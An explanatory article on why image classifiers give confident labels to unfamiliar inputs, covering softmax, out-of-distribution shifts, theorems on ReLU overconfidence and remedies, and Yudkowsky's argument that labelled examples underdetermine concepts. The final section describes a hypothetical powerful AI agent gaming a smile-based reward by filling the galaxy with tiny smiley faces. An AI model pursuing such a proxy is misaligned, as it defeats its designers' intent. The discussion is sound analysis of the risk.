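# How image classifiers behave on unfamiliar inputs, and why their answers differ from what designers meant

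## What an image classifier computes and what its designers expect of it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Engineers collect pictures that people have labelled and adjust a neural network (a large formula with many tunable numbers, called weights) until its answers match the labels, rather than writing the rule by hand. Such classifiers sort photographs, analyse X-rays and identify objects on the road for driving systems. A good classifier is usually right on new pictures of the same kind as the training pictures. On other pictures it still returns a label, often with a high confidence score, and the label can look senseless to a person. Much of the explanation lies in what the network computes and which of its behaviours training constrains.

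### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) starts with a classifier that labels a grey picture of two pixels by two as a cat, chicken or dog. For each class, the classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, by taking a weighted sum of the four pixel values and adding a constant. Each class has its own weights and constant, so the classifier has twelve weights and three constants in total. A modern network puts many layers before this final step. The last of those layers produces features, a list of numbers that summarises the picture, and the network computes the logits from weighted sums of these features instead of pixels.

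Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. For $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a picture gets a logit of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for chicken. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier answers "cat", and its softmax confidence, the largest probability, is 67%.

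In this formula, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Logits of −10, −11 and −12 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, so a picture that scores badly on every class can get the same confidence as one that scores well on its best class. Tripling 2, 1 and 0 to 6, 3 and 0 keeps their order but widens the gaps, which raises the confidence from 67% to 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many of classifiers' confident wrong answers to the fast growth of the exponential.

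### Training and the held-out test

For training, each label becomes a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other. Numbering the classes 1, 2, 3 and 4 would be simpler, but *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), another textbook, warns that this would place class 2 nearer to class 3 than to class 4, an ordering that the classes do not have. A loss function then scores the network's output against the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single picture comes down to

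$$\text{loss} = -\log p_{\text{true class}}$$

With the probabilities above, the loss is 0.41 if the picture really shows a cat, 1.41 if it shows a dog and 2.41 if it shows a chicken. The training program takes a small batch of pictures, computes the average loss, works out how each weight affects it, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats this with the next batch, going through the whole collection many times. For a cat picture, each step raises the cat logit and lowers the other two. Widening the gap between the correct logit and the others always lowers the loss further, even on pictures the network already gets right, because the loss reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits produce.

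A network could do well on its training pictures by memorising them, so engineers hold back some labelled pictures and measure accuracy on those. The process that produced the training pictures (the cameras, the websites, the habits of the people who took and labelled them) is called the training distribution, and the test pictures normally come from it too. *Dive into Deep Learning* argues that learning a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the training and test distributions relate. If people swapped the words "cat" and "dog" tomorrow, the pictures would stay the same, but every correct label for a cat or dog would become wrong. A test accuracy of 95% is therefore an estimate for more pictures of the same kind, with no guarantee for other kinds. Even a collection of millions is a tiny fraction of the pictures a camera or computer could produce.

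### No way to answer "neither"

A classifier's softmax probabilities add up to one over the classes it was trained on, whatever the picture shows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier given a picture of an airplane. If the airplane produces logits of 1.5 for cat and −1.5 for dog, the output is "cat" with 95% confidence. The closest the classifier can come to declining to answer is an even split of 50% each, but a blurry animal that could be either a cat or a dog can produce the same split.

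*Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) traces the problem to softmax's closed-world assumption that every input belongs to one of the predefined classes. *Teacher-Explorer-Student Learning* (2021) argues that softmax measures each class only relative to the other known classes, so training teaches the network to pick the best match and never to reject an input. In practice, users submit images that fit none of the classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The classifier should reject the selfies but will instead label them as some dish.

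Engineers can change the output layer by giving each class its own yes-or-no output, so that all of them can be low at once, or by adding an extra class for "anything else", with its own training pictures. Li and colleagues tried the extra class on a small scale. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, filled the extra class with cups and skyscrapers, and then showed the network dozens of other kinds of object. It handled bottles and cans well, since these resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An "anything else" class seems to work when its designers can guess what kinds of unfamiliar inputs the network will receive, which they often cannot do.

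### Kinds of unfamiliar picture

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different process than the training images. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for methods that detect such inputs. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its picture-label pairs fall where the training distribution has almost none. A car is OOD for a classifier of animals because the training set has no pictures of cars labeled "car".

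Pictures can be unfamiliar in their appearance or in their subject. Under covariate shift, the appearance changes but the correct label is still one of the trained classes, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is shown cartoons of them. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines this as a change in $P(x)$, the distribution of images, with $P(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels given the image, held fixed. Under semantic shift, the picture shows something that belongs to none of the trained classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of each that applies to a driving system. Seeing familiar categories at night is a covariate shift, and seeing a bicycle is a semantic shift if the training data never included one.

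OOD inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training images. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) built three sets of test images that cover the whole range.

| Task | Training images | Covariate shift | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading digits | Handwritten digits | Digits from other sources, such as house numbers | Letters and clothing on a similar plain background | Textures, objects, scenes |
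| Naming objects | Small photographs in ten classes | The same ten classes from another collection, or with added corruption | Photographs of other kinds of object | Digits, clothing, textures |
| Finding COVID-19 in chest X-rays | X-rays from one regional image bank | X-rays from other sources | Bone X-rays and CT scans | Digits, everyday objects, textures |

The boundary between near and far inputs is imprecise. *OpenOOD* (2022), the forerunner of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, calls a test collection "near" if only its subject differs from the training pictures and "far" if its appearance obviously differs as well. This definition works for ten classes. For ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training pictures, Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by subject, so they used how hard each collection was for existing methods to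 detect. The finding that far inputs are easier to detect on ImageNet therefore follows partly from how "far" was defined.

Taken literally, "out-of-distribution" covers both the cartoon cat and the airplane, but much of the work on detection uses the term only for semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025), for instance, counts covariate-shifted pictures as in-distribution because the classifier should be able to label them.

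An adversarial example is an ordinary picture, such as a clear photograph of a cat, whose pixels someone has changed by amounts too small to see, chosen to change the classifier's answer. The two versions look the same to a person, but the classifier labels the original "cat" and the altered one "dog". In their survey, Yang and colleagues class adversarial examples as covariate shift, which is defensible in principle because a different process produced the pixels. But a cartoon cat looks unfamiliar to anyone, and people can draw one without having studied the classifier. Adversarial examples also differ from fooling images, which people cannot recognise as anything but a classifier labels with high confidence. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in a brief that, more generally, people cannot always guess which inputs will look different to the model.

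### What designers expect

People who build or use a classifier commonly expect three things of it, often without saying so. They expect its confidence to fall as pictures become less familiar. They expect a label such as "cat" to stand for the intended concept, which is what the designers mean by the word, including how they would apply it to pictures outside the training set. And they expect its errors to resemble human errors. Training does not directly enforce any of these expectations.

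*Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) describes two fields of research as motivated by the expectation that confidence should be low when the distribution shifts. This expectation is easy to confuse with calibration, which requires that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that the networks of its day were more accurate than those of a decade earlier but no longer well calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer families are both accurate and well calibrated. Training with cross-entropy does push networks toward calibration, and with unlimited data and a flexible enough network it should recover the true probabilities, but only for pictures from the training distribution. The loss contains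 no term for any other picture, so good calibration on the test set does not determine how the network behaves on pictures of airplanes.

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on handwritten digits and fed it random noise. Its average confidence on the noise was 91%. Even so, a randomly chosen test digit got higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. Confidence was therefore useless at face value but still carried some information when compared across images. How far that holds depends on the network and the input. For one common type of network, researchers have proved that confidence can climb towards 100% as an input moves ever further from the training data.

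Lower confidence is clearly desirable for the airplane, but it may not be for the cartoon cat. Designers want a blurry dog to get the label "dog", preferably with confidence, and they build networks so that shifting an object sideways barely changes the answer. Li and colleagues point out that a network built to ignore changes in appearance is poorly suited to detecting them.

The loss measures agreement with the labels on the training pictures only. If every cat in the training set sat on a sofa and every dog stood on grass, a rule that used only the background would get a very low loss. Such a rule is a shortcut, meaning that it works on the training distribution through a cue, here the background, that is not part of the intended concept. A classifier's labels can also differ from the intended concepts without any misleading background. In one demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a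 network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of the dogs largely overlapped with those of the cats, and a standard score based on distances between features distinguished dogs from the trained classes hardly better than chance (0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). The network had never needed to separate cats from dogs in training, so its label "cat" could work well for sorting cats from airplanes and trucks without matching what people mean by the word.

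The ordinary loss, cross-entropy, also doesn't measure how sensible a mistake looks. It depends only on the probability the network gives the true class, so a network that gives a tabby 67% for "cat" has the same loss whether the other 33% goes to "dog" or to "truck". The standard coding of labels treats a dog as equally distant from a cat and from a car, which Yang and colleagues call unreasonable in their survey. Engineers can weight some mistakes more heavily afterwards, for example by counting a missed disease as ten times worse than a false alarm, but someone has to specify those weights. Networks may still make human-looking mistakes indirectly, since cats and dogs share shapes and fur that trucks lack, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

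### Loss, learned rule and goal

The training loss, the learned rule and an agent's goal are different things, but writers on AI sometimes conflate them by saying that a classifier "learned the wrong objective". The training loss is a formula that engineers choose. Calculating it requires the true label, so it is no longer used once training ends. The learned rule is the mapping from pictures to labels that the trained network computes, and it applies to any picture. A goal belongs to an agent, which is a system that selects actions for their results. For example, a delivery robot that finds another route when a door is locked has the goal of reaching the address.

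A plain classifier has a loss and a learned rule, but no goal. It takes in one picture and outputs a list of probabilities, which it does not select for any effect on the world. The loss does not determine a single rule. *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that many different settings of a deep network's weights predict accurately. Settings with equally low loss may disagree on pictures from outside the training distribution. Saying that a classifier has "the wrong objective" can therefore mean that the engineers chose a poor loss, or that the learned rule differs from the intended concept, which can happen even when the loss is just what the engineers wanted.

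## Mathematical results on confidence far from the training data

Many image classifiers alternate weighted sums with the ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\text{ReLU}(t) = \max(0, t)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This structure is simple enough that researchers could prove that the classifier's confidence nearly always approaches 100% as inputs grow far larger than any in the training set. Real images have a maximum brightness, so their pixel values never get that large. On many of the unfamiliar images that researchers have tried, confidence falls instead.

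### Why the logits end up following straight lines

Take a network with one input $x$, two ReLU units and the output

$$f(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 3\max(0, x - 1)$$

For negative $x$, both units output zero, and so does the network. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active, and the output is $2x$. Above 1, both are active, and the output is $2x - 3(x - 1) = 3 - x$. The graph has three straight pieces. On the last, the output falls by 1 each time $x$ increases by 1, however large $x$ gets.

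In an image classifier built from ReLU units, each unit is either on or off for a given image. While the on-off pattern stays fixed, every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, and a network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) point out in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual kinds of pooling all preserve this piecewise affine structure.

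Multiplying every pixel value of an image $x$ by a growing factor $a$ moves the input along a ray that starts at the origin (the input with all values zero) and passes through $x$. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return. Because there are only finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as $a$ grows.

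### The overconfidence theorem

Write the logits in region $l$ as $V^l x + b^l$, where each row of the matrix $V^l$ holds the pixel weights of one class. Hein and colleagues require that no $V^l$ has two identical rows. They then prove that for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ whose softmax probability satisfies

$$\lim_{a \to \infty} p_k(ax) = 1$$

The proof takes four steps.

1. Beyond some value of $a$, the ray stays in one region, so the logit of class $i$ is $a\,(v_i \cdot x) + b_i$, where $v_i$ is that class's row.
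2. The number $v_i \cdot x$ is the rate at which the logit of class $i$ grows. Since the rows differ, two classes can have equal rates only if $x$ lies exactly on a particular flat surface, and such surfaces have zero volume. For almost every $x$, one class $k$ therefore has the highest rate.
3. The gap between the logit of class $k$ and that of any other class grows in proportion to $a$, and in the end it outweighs the constants $b_i$.
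4. The softmax probability of class $k$ is 1 divided by 1 plus a sum of terms $e^{-\text{gap}}$. Every one of those terms shrinks to zero.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, whose logits along some ray are $0.3a$ and $0.1a$. At $a = 10$ the logits are 3 and 1, and the confidence is 0.88. At $a = 50$ they are 15 and 5, and the confidence is 0.99995. Logits of $-0.1a$ and $-0.3a$ give the same confidences because the gap between them is the same, so the winning class may fit the input less and less well as its probability approaches 1.

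The condition on the rows is weak. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would break it, and a violation in one region would exempt only the inputs in that region from the result. Adjusting the outputs afterwards does not help either. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant. In the example, dividing by 5 only moves the point where confidence reaches 0.99995 from $a = 50$ to $a = 250$.

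Softmax and cross-entropy do not produce the effect by themselves. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, an older design that can be trained with the same loss. Each logit in these networks is a sum of terms that shrink with the input's distance from stored training examples. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the network gives each of $K$ classes a probability of about $1/K$.

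### Pixel values have a ceiling

Pixel values normally lie between 0 and 1, and multiplying an image by 50 takes most of them far outside that range, to values no camera or screen can produce. Because the theorem's limit concerns such inputs, Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly apply to images.

They measured the smallest factor by which images of uniform random noise had to be multiplied for the classifier to reach 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It was 8.1 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They then clipped the enlarged noise back into the valid range and counted how often confidence was still above 95%. This happened for 98.7% of the images on the MNIST network and for 99.9% on each of the other two.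 At a factor of 28, clipping sets about 96% of the values in uniform noise to the maximum, leaving an almost white picture with a few darker specks. This is still a valid image, so extreme confidence is possible inside the range even though the theorem does not guarantee it there.

The same networks' confidence was less extreme on inputs that had not been scaled up. Hein and colleagues averaged the softmax confidence of their CIFAR-10 network over several datasets, after ordinary training and after each of two remedies they proposed.

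| Input to the CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary training | Noise added to training | Worst-case noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| Photographs from 100 other classes (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

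After ordinary training, confidence on the wrong kinds of picture is much too high, since none of the ten labels fits a house number, but it is lower than on the test images in every row except the last. The MNIST network averaged 46% on smoothed noise, whereas Hendrycks and Gimpel had found 91% with a different digit network and different noise, so confidence on noise can differ widely between experiments. For the last row, the team searched near each noise image for changes that raise confidence, a technique that also produces fooling images.

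The first remedy mixes an equal number of noise images into the training set and adds a term to the loss that penalises the network's highest class probability on them. The second, called adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), applies the penalty to the highest-confidence image it can find near each noise image, changing any pixel value by up to 0.3. Neither remedy noticeably harmed accuracy, and ACET lowered confidence on noise to 10%, the lowest possible value for ten classes. But both remedies barely lowered confidence on photographs of other objects, which look far more like CIFAR-10 images than noise does.

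ACET does not remove the limit either, since the network is still made of ReLU units. For the CIFAR-10 network, it raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3. For digits, the factor rose to about $3 \times 10^{15}$, too large for the problem to arise in practice, but for a network trained on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. The SVHN network still assigned more than 95% confidence to half of the clipped noise images.

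### Drift towards a constant answer

Falling confidence on unfamiliar images may be part of a wider pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs drift towards one fixed answer, whatever the input shows. The fixed answer is close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the answer with the lowest average training loss among those that ignore the input. In symbols, for training labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$, it is

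$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

With cross-entropy loss, the constant answer gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training set. For ten equally common classes, that is 10% each, so drifting towards it means losing confidence. In an unbalanced training set, drifting towards it can instead produce high confidence. If 95% of the training X-rays are healthy, the constant answer is "healthy" with 95% confidence.

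Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on versions with covariate shifts. For ImageNet, the shifted images were sketches and artistic renditions of the same objects. For a dataset of product photographs, they were clip art of the same products. Other shifts included corrupted CIFAR-10 images, blurred faces, skin photographs of patients from another country, and new subtypes of familiar classes. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, the team trained a small classifier to separate its images from the training images, and scored the set between 0.5 (indistinguishable) and 1 (perfectly separable). The higher the score, the closer the network's outputs tended to be to the constant answer.

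Each data point in this comparison is an average over a whole collection, so the network can still give confident wrong answers on individual images without contradicting the trend. The review dataset is also weaker evidence than the rest, because the team kept only shifted reviews that the network had misclassified.

The proposed explanation is that the weights in a trained network's later layers respond mainly to a few directions in feature space. Features of training images lie largely along those directions, but features of unfamiliar images overlap with them less. Each multiplication by the weights therefore produces smaller numbers for unfamiliar images, and the shrinkage compounds from layer to layer. By the last layer, the output comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage on rotated digits,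 noisy CIFAR-10 images and sketches of ImageNet objects. When they set the features at a late layer to zero, so that only the biases contributed, the output came close to the constant answer.

Shrinking outputs alone would explain the cross-entropy results, since equal logits give equal probabilities. The team therefore also trained networks that output a mean and a variance. The predicted variance rose as inputs became less familiar. A move toward the constant answer requires this rise, but a general shrinkage of outputs would not produce it.

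The supporting theory is narrower than the experiments, covering only ReLU networks with two classes, at most one bias (in the last layer) and inputs of length at most 1. For deep and wide networks of this kind, Kang and colleagues prove that the outputs stay large only if the features at every layer keep a component along a single direction. They hypothesize that unfamiliar images usually lack this component, and they support this with measurements but do not prove it.

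Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial examples on digits produced larger features than the original images and moved the outputs further from the constant answer. This is plausible because an attacker chooses the changes to suit the network's weights. The other exception was a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Its outputs reverted towards the constant answer when the faces were blurred, but under impulse noise, which scatters wrong pixel values over the image, its features grew and it predicted higher ages. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, an unfamiliar input that contains a strong version of a learned cue can push a network towards a more extreme answer.

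Drifting to the constant answer does not make a standard classifier abstain. Kang and colleagues set up a task that gives a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a label chosen blindly gets −3.5 on average, so the constant answer for a network that predicts rewards is to abstain. Such a network abstained more often as images became noisier, while a standard classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training.

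### How both results can hold

Both results can hold for the same network. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number $a$ multiplies every logit by $a$. If an unfamiliar image produces a gap of only 0.1 between two logits, the confidence is 52%, close to the constant answer of 50% for two equally common classes. Multiplying the pixel values by 100 raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%. The theory of Kang and colleagues applies to the original image, whose length is at most 1, while the theorem of Hein and colleagues describes what happens as the scaled image grows.

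Hein and colleagues keep one image and enlarge its pixel values without limit, while most of the shifts that Kang and colleagues tested change what the image looks like but keep its pixel values ordinary. Photographs of an airplane and a cat differ in this way too. The theorem therefore explains the 80% confidence on house numbers poorly, although it does prove that a ReLU network's confidence doesn't have to fall as inputs get farther from the training data.

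Behavior far from the training data matters more when an input can grow without limit. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) considers networks that predict a patient's disease from a brain scan and the time of the prediction, and extends the analysis to cases where only some inputs, such as time, grow. On synthetic and real data, predictions reached their limiting distribution at realistic horizons, a few years beyond the observed time points.

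### Averaging over the last layer's weights

The climb to 100% depends on using a single fixed value for each weight. A finite training set leaves the weights somewhat uncertain, so a Bayesian network uses a probability distribution over them and averages its predictions over that distribution. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that for two classes, doing this in the last layer is enough to prevent the climb. They mostly used a Laplace approximation, a bell-shaped distribution centred on the trained weights, whose width depends on how sharply the loss rises around them. Engineers can add it to a trained network without retraining.

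Let $m$ be the average gap between the two logits and $s$ its standard deviation under the distribution of weights. The probability of the first class is then approximately

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2 / 8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Far along a ray, $m$ and $s$ both grow in proportion to $a$, so the fraction settles at a constant. In the worked example the gap was $0.2a$. If its standard deviation is also $0.2a$, the confidence is 78% at $a = 10$ and 83% at $a = 50$, and it stays at about 83% however large $a$ becomes. In general, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limiting confidence is at most

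$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\pi \lambda_{\min} / 8}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the vector of average last-layer weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance of the weight distribution in any direction. This is always below 1, but if the data pin the weights down tightly in even one direction, the bound can be very close to 1.

In their experiments, a network for two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes had an average confidence of 98.9% on noise enlarged by a factor of 100. The Bayesian last layer reduced this to 50.6%, almost an even split, but it also reduced confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4%. The choice of width balances these two effects. The team tuned it using uniform noise as the unfamiliar input, which makes the method's success on enlarged noise less surprising.

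The proof does not extend to more than two classes, and experiments with more classes had mixed results. With noise enlarged by a factor of 2,000, the last-layer method lowered the confidence of a ten-class CIFAR-10 network from 98.7% to 17.4%. On ten-class MNIST, confidence stayed at 99.9% with that method but fell to 55.6% with an approximation over all layers, which takes more computation. A guarantee in the limit is also of little use for ordinary pixel values, where Bayesian uncertainty can fail to detect unfamiliar images.

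The classes become equally probable in the limit only if $s$ grows faster than $m$. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) achieves this by adding a random function built from infinitely many ReLU units, whose variance grows with the cube of $a$ instead of the square, so the denominator outgrows the numerator. The method assumes that the training data lie around the origin, where the added function is negligible and leaves the predictions almost unchanged. In its basic form, the added function responds to the size of the pixel values regardless of what they depict.

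Another common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several ReLU networks and compare their outputs. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several standard measures computed from such a group also approach fixed values as inputs move further from the training data. Each network's probability for one class approaches 1, so the group's average comes to depend only on how many networks favor each class.

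### Normalisation and transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together. They usually replace ReLU with GELU, a similar but smooth function, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GELU network diverged in both directions when measured, although a single GELU unit is nearly flat for large negative inputs and nearly straight for large positive ones.

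Layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a list of features so that their average and spread take fixed values however large the original numbers were, makes a bigger difference. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied it in the limit of infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent. Including the operation anywhere in such a network keeps expected outputs bounded for every training set and every input, whereas without it some training sets lead to expected outputs that grow without bound. In small experiments on curves, ordinary ReLU networks continued the last straight line past the data, while networks with one normalisation step soon levelled off.

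The guarantee depends on training. Ziomek and colleagues also prove that, even with layer normalisation, there can be weights that fit the training data equally well but produce outputs of any size. Their theorems cover networks trained to predict numbers with a squared-error loss, not classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

Where the normalisation sits also matters. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, show that normalisation inside a transformer's blocks does not by itself bound the output, because residual connections carry the unnormalised numbers around it. A final normalisation just before the output does. For features $z$ with $d$ entries, and with learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, the normalised features satisfy

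$$\lVert \text{LN}(z) \rVert \le \lVert \gamma \rVert_\infty \sqrt{d} + \lVert \beta \rVert$$

The same bound can limit a classifier's confidence. If the logits are weighted sums of features whose length cannot exceed a fixed number, the gaps between logits are also bounded, so confidence has a ceiling below 100%. That ceiling may be too high to be useful. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports a small vision transformer for handwritten digits whose features had an average length of about 907 before the final normalisation and 12.7 after it. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, features of length 12.7 can still produce a logit gap of 12.7, which means 99.9997% confidence when there are only two classes.

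It is less clear whether vision transformers drift towards a constant answer on unfamiliar photographs. Kang and colleagues saw the same shrinkage in small image networks with layer normalisation, but their main experiments included only one transformer, a text model for Amazon reviews. After a final normalisation the features can hardly get shorter, so any drift would have to come from features pointing away from the directions the class weights respond to.

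A model's outputs can be bounded and still be wrong. Naim and colleagues trained transformers to infer a polynomial from examples of its values and predict the next value. When the coefficients came from a range ten times wider than in training, the average squared error for straight lines rose from 0.000009 to 27, although classical regression solves the task exactly. The predictions levelled off at fixed values regardless of the examples. A transformer trained without the final normalisation did not have this limit, but its errors still grew sharply.

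## The argument that labelled images do not settle which concept is learned

The mathematics of confidence does not determine which label a classifier will give to an unfamiliar image. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Magical Categories* (2008) that the training images alone cannot determine this either. Many rules fit those images equally well, so something besides the data has to select one. Yudkowsky was worried about machines that learn human values from examples, but his argument applies to any classifier.

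### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose that pictures of faces differ in only three yes/no attributes: whether the mouth turns up, whether the face is real rather than drawn, and whether the picture is in colour. These combine into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. A rule assigns "smile" or "no smile" to each of the eight, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. Someone now labels five of the inputs.

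| Mouth turns up | Real person | Colour | Label given | Rule A: mouth turns up | Rule B: real person whose mouth turns up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | smile | smile | smile |
| yes | yes | no | smile | smile | smile |
| no | yes | yes | no smile | no smile | no smile |
| no | yes | no | no smile | no smile | no smile |
| no | no | no | no smile | no smile | no smile |
| yes | no | yes | none | smile | no smile |
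| yes | no | no | none | smile | no smile |
| no | no | yes | none | no smile | no smile |

Each label eliminates half of the remaining rules, so five labels reduce the number from 256 to 8. Rules A and B are two of those eight. They agree on all five labelled inputs but disagree on drawn smiles, and a designer could mean either by "smile". Yudkowsky's example is the *Mona Lisa*, a painting that someone sorting artworks might well count as smiling.

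For each unlabelled input, even the colour drawing of a frown, four of the eight remaining rules give "smile" and four give "no smile". Counting the rules therefore doesn't help to label these inputs. A learner can choose only through its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. In a neural network, this bias comes from the arrangement of the layers, the starting weights and the training procedure.

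With $n$ yes/no attributes and $m$ different labelled inputs, the number of remaining rules is

$$2^{\,2^n - m}$$

Yudkowsky applies the same count to black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images, a number with 19,729 digits, and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ possible rules for sorting them into two classes. A million labelled images would subtract only a million from that 19,729-digit exponent. A learner with no inductive bias would need a label for every possible image.

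No real network could compute most of these rules. One with 25 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 800 million bits in total, so it can compute at most $2^{800{,}000{,}000}$ different rules. Choosing a network therefore excludes nearly every possible rule before training starts, which is a strong inductive bias.

Sometimes the labels contain none of the information needed to decide a new case. Yudkowsky imagines training an AI on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece and then asking whether it is murder to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage. Nobody was on life support then, so the considerations that make the case difficult did not affect the labels. The designers may not have decided the question themselves, in which case their intended concept is incomplete too.

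### The exchange with Hibbard

*Magical Categories* is a response to the scientist Bill Hibbard. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed protecting people from highly intelligent machines by giving the machines emotions instead of laws, because he thought laws were always ambiguous. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then permanently build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as their values, so that the powerful machines would be rewarded when people were happy. Hibbard warned against reducing those values to a single number, because a machine that maximised average happiness, for example, might gain from the deaths of unhappy people.

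Yudkowsky objected that other things could produce the same reward. His example in a 2003 mailing-list exchange with Hibbard was quintillions of tiny mannequins. In a 2006 draft book chapter, he asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. A classifier alone could only mislabel such pictures. The danger arises when a powerful agent uses the classifier's output as its goal and looks for the easiest way to get a high score.

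Hibbard (2006) replied by email that anyone able to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could also build a system that recognises human expressions more accurately than people do and "will certainly not be fooled" by tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called the scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face. He added that even simple networks can learn that distinction. He also complained that Yudkowsky had linked his proposal to a story, possibly a legend, about an army network that detected cloudy weather instead of tanks.

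Yudkowsky (2006) answered that a network the size of a galaxy would make the same mistake if it learned from the same examples. While the machine is still weak, it cannot make microscopic smileys, so nobody can label one "not a smile". In a second email, he distinguished telling two pictures apart from putting them in the intended class. Any program can tell two pictures apart by comparing their pixels, but nothing in the pixels marks a picture as an example of a smile. A network could represent drawn and real smiles with quite different features and still label both "smile".

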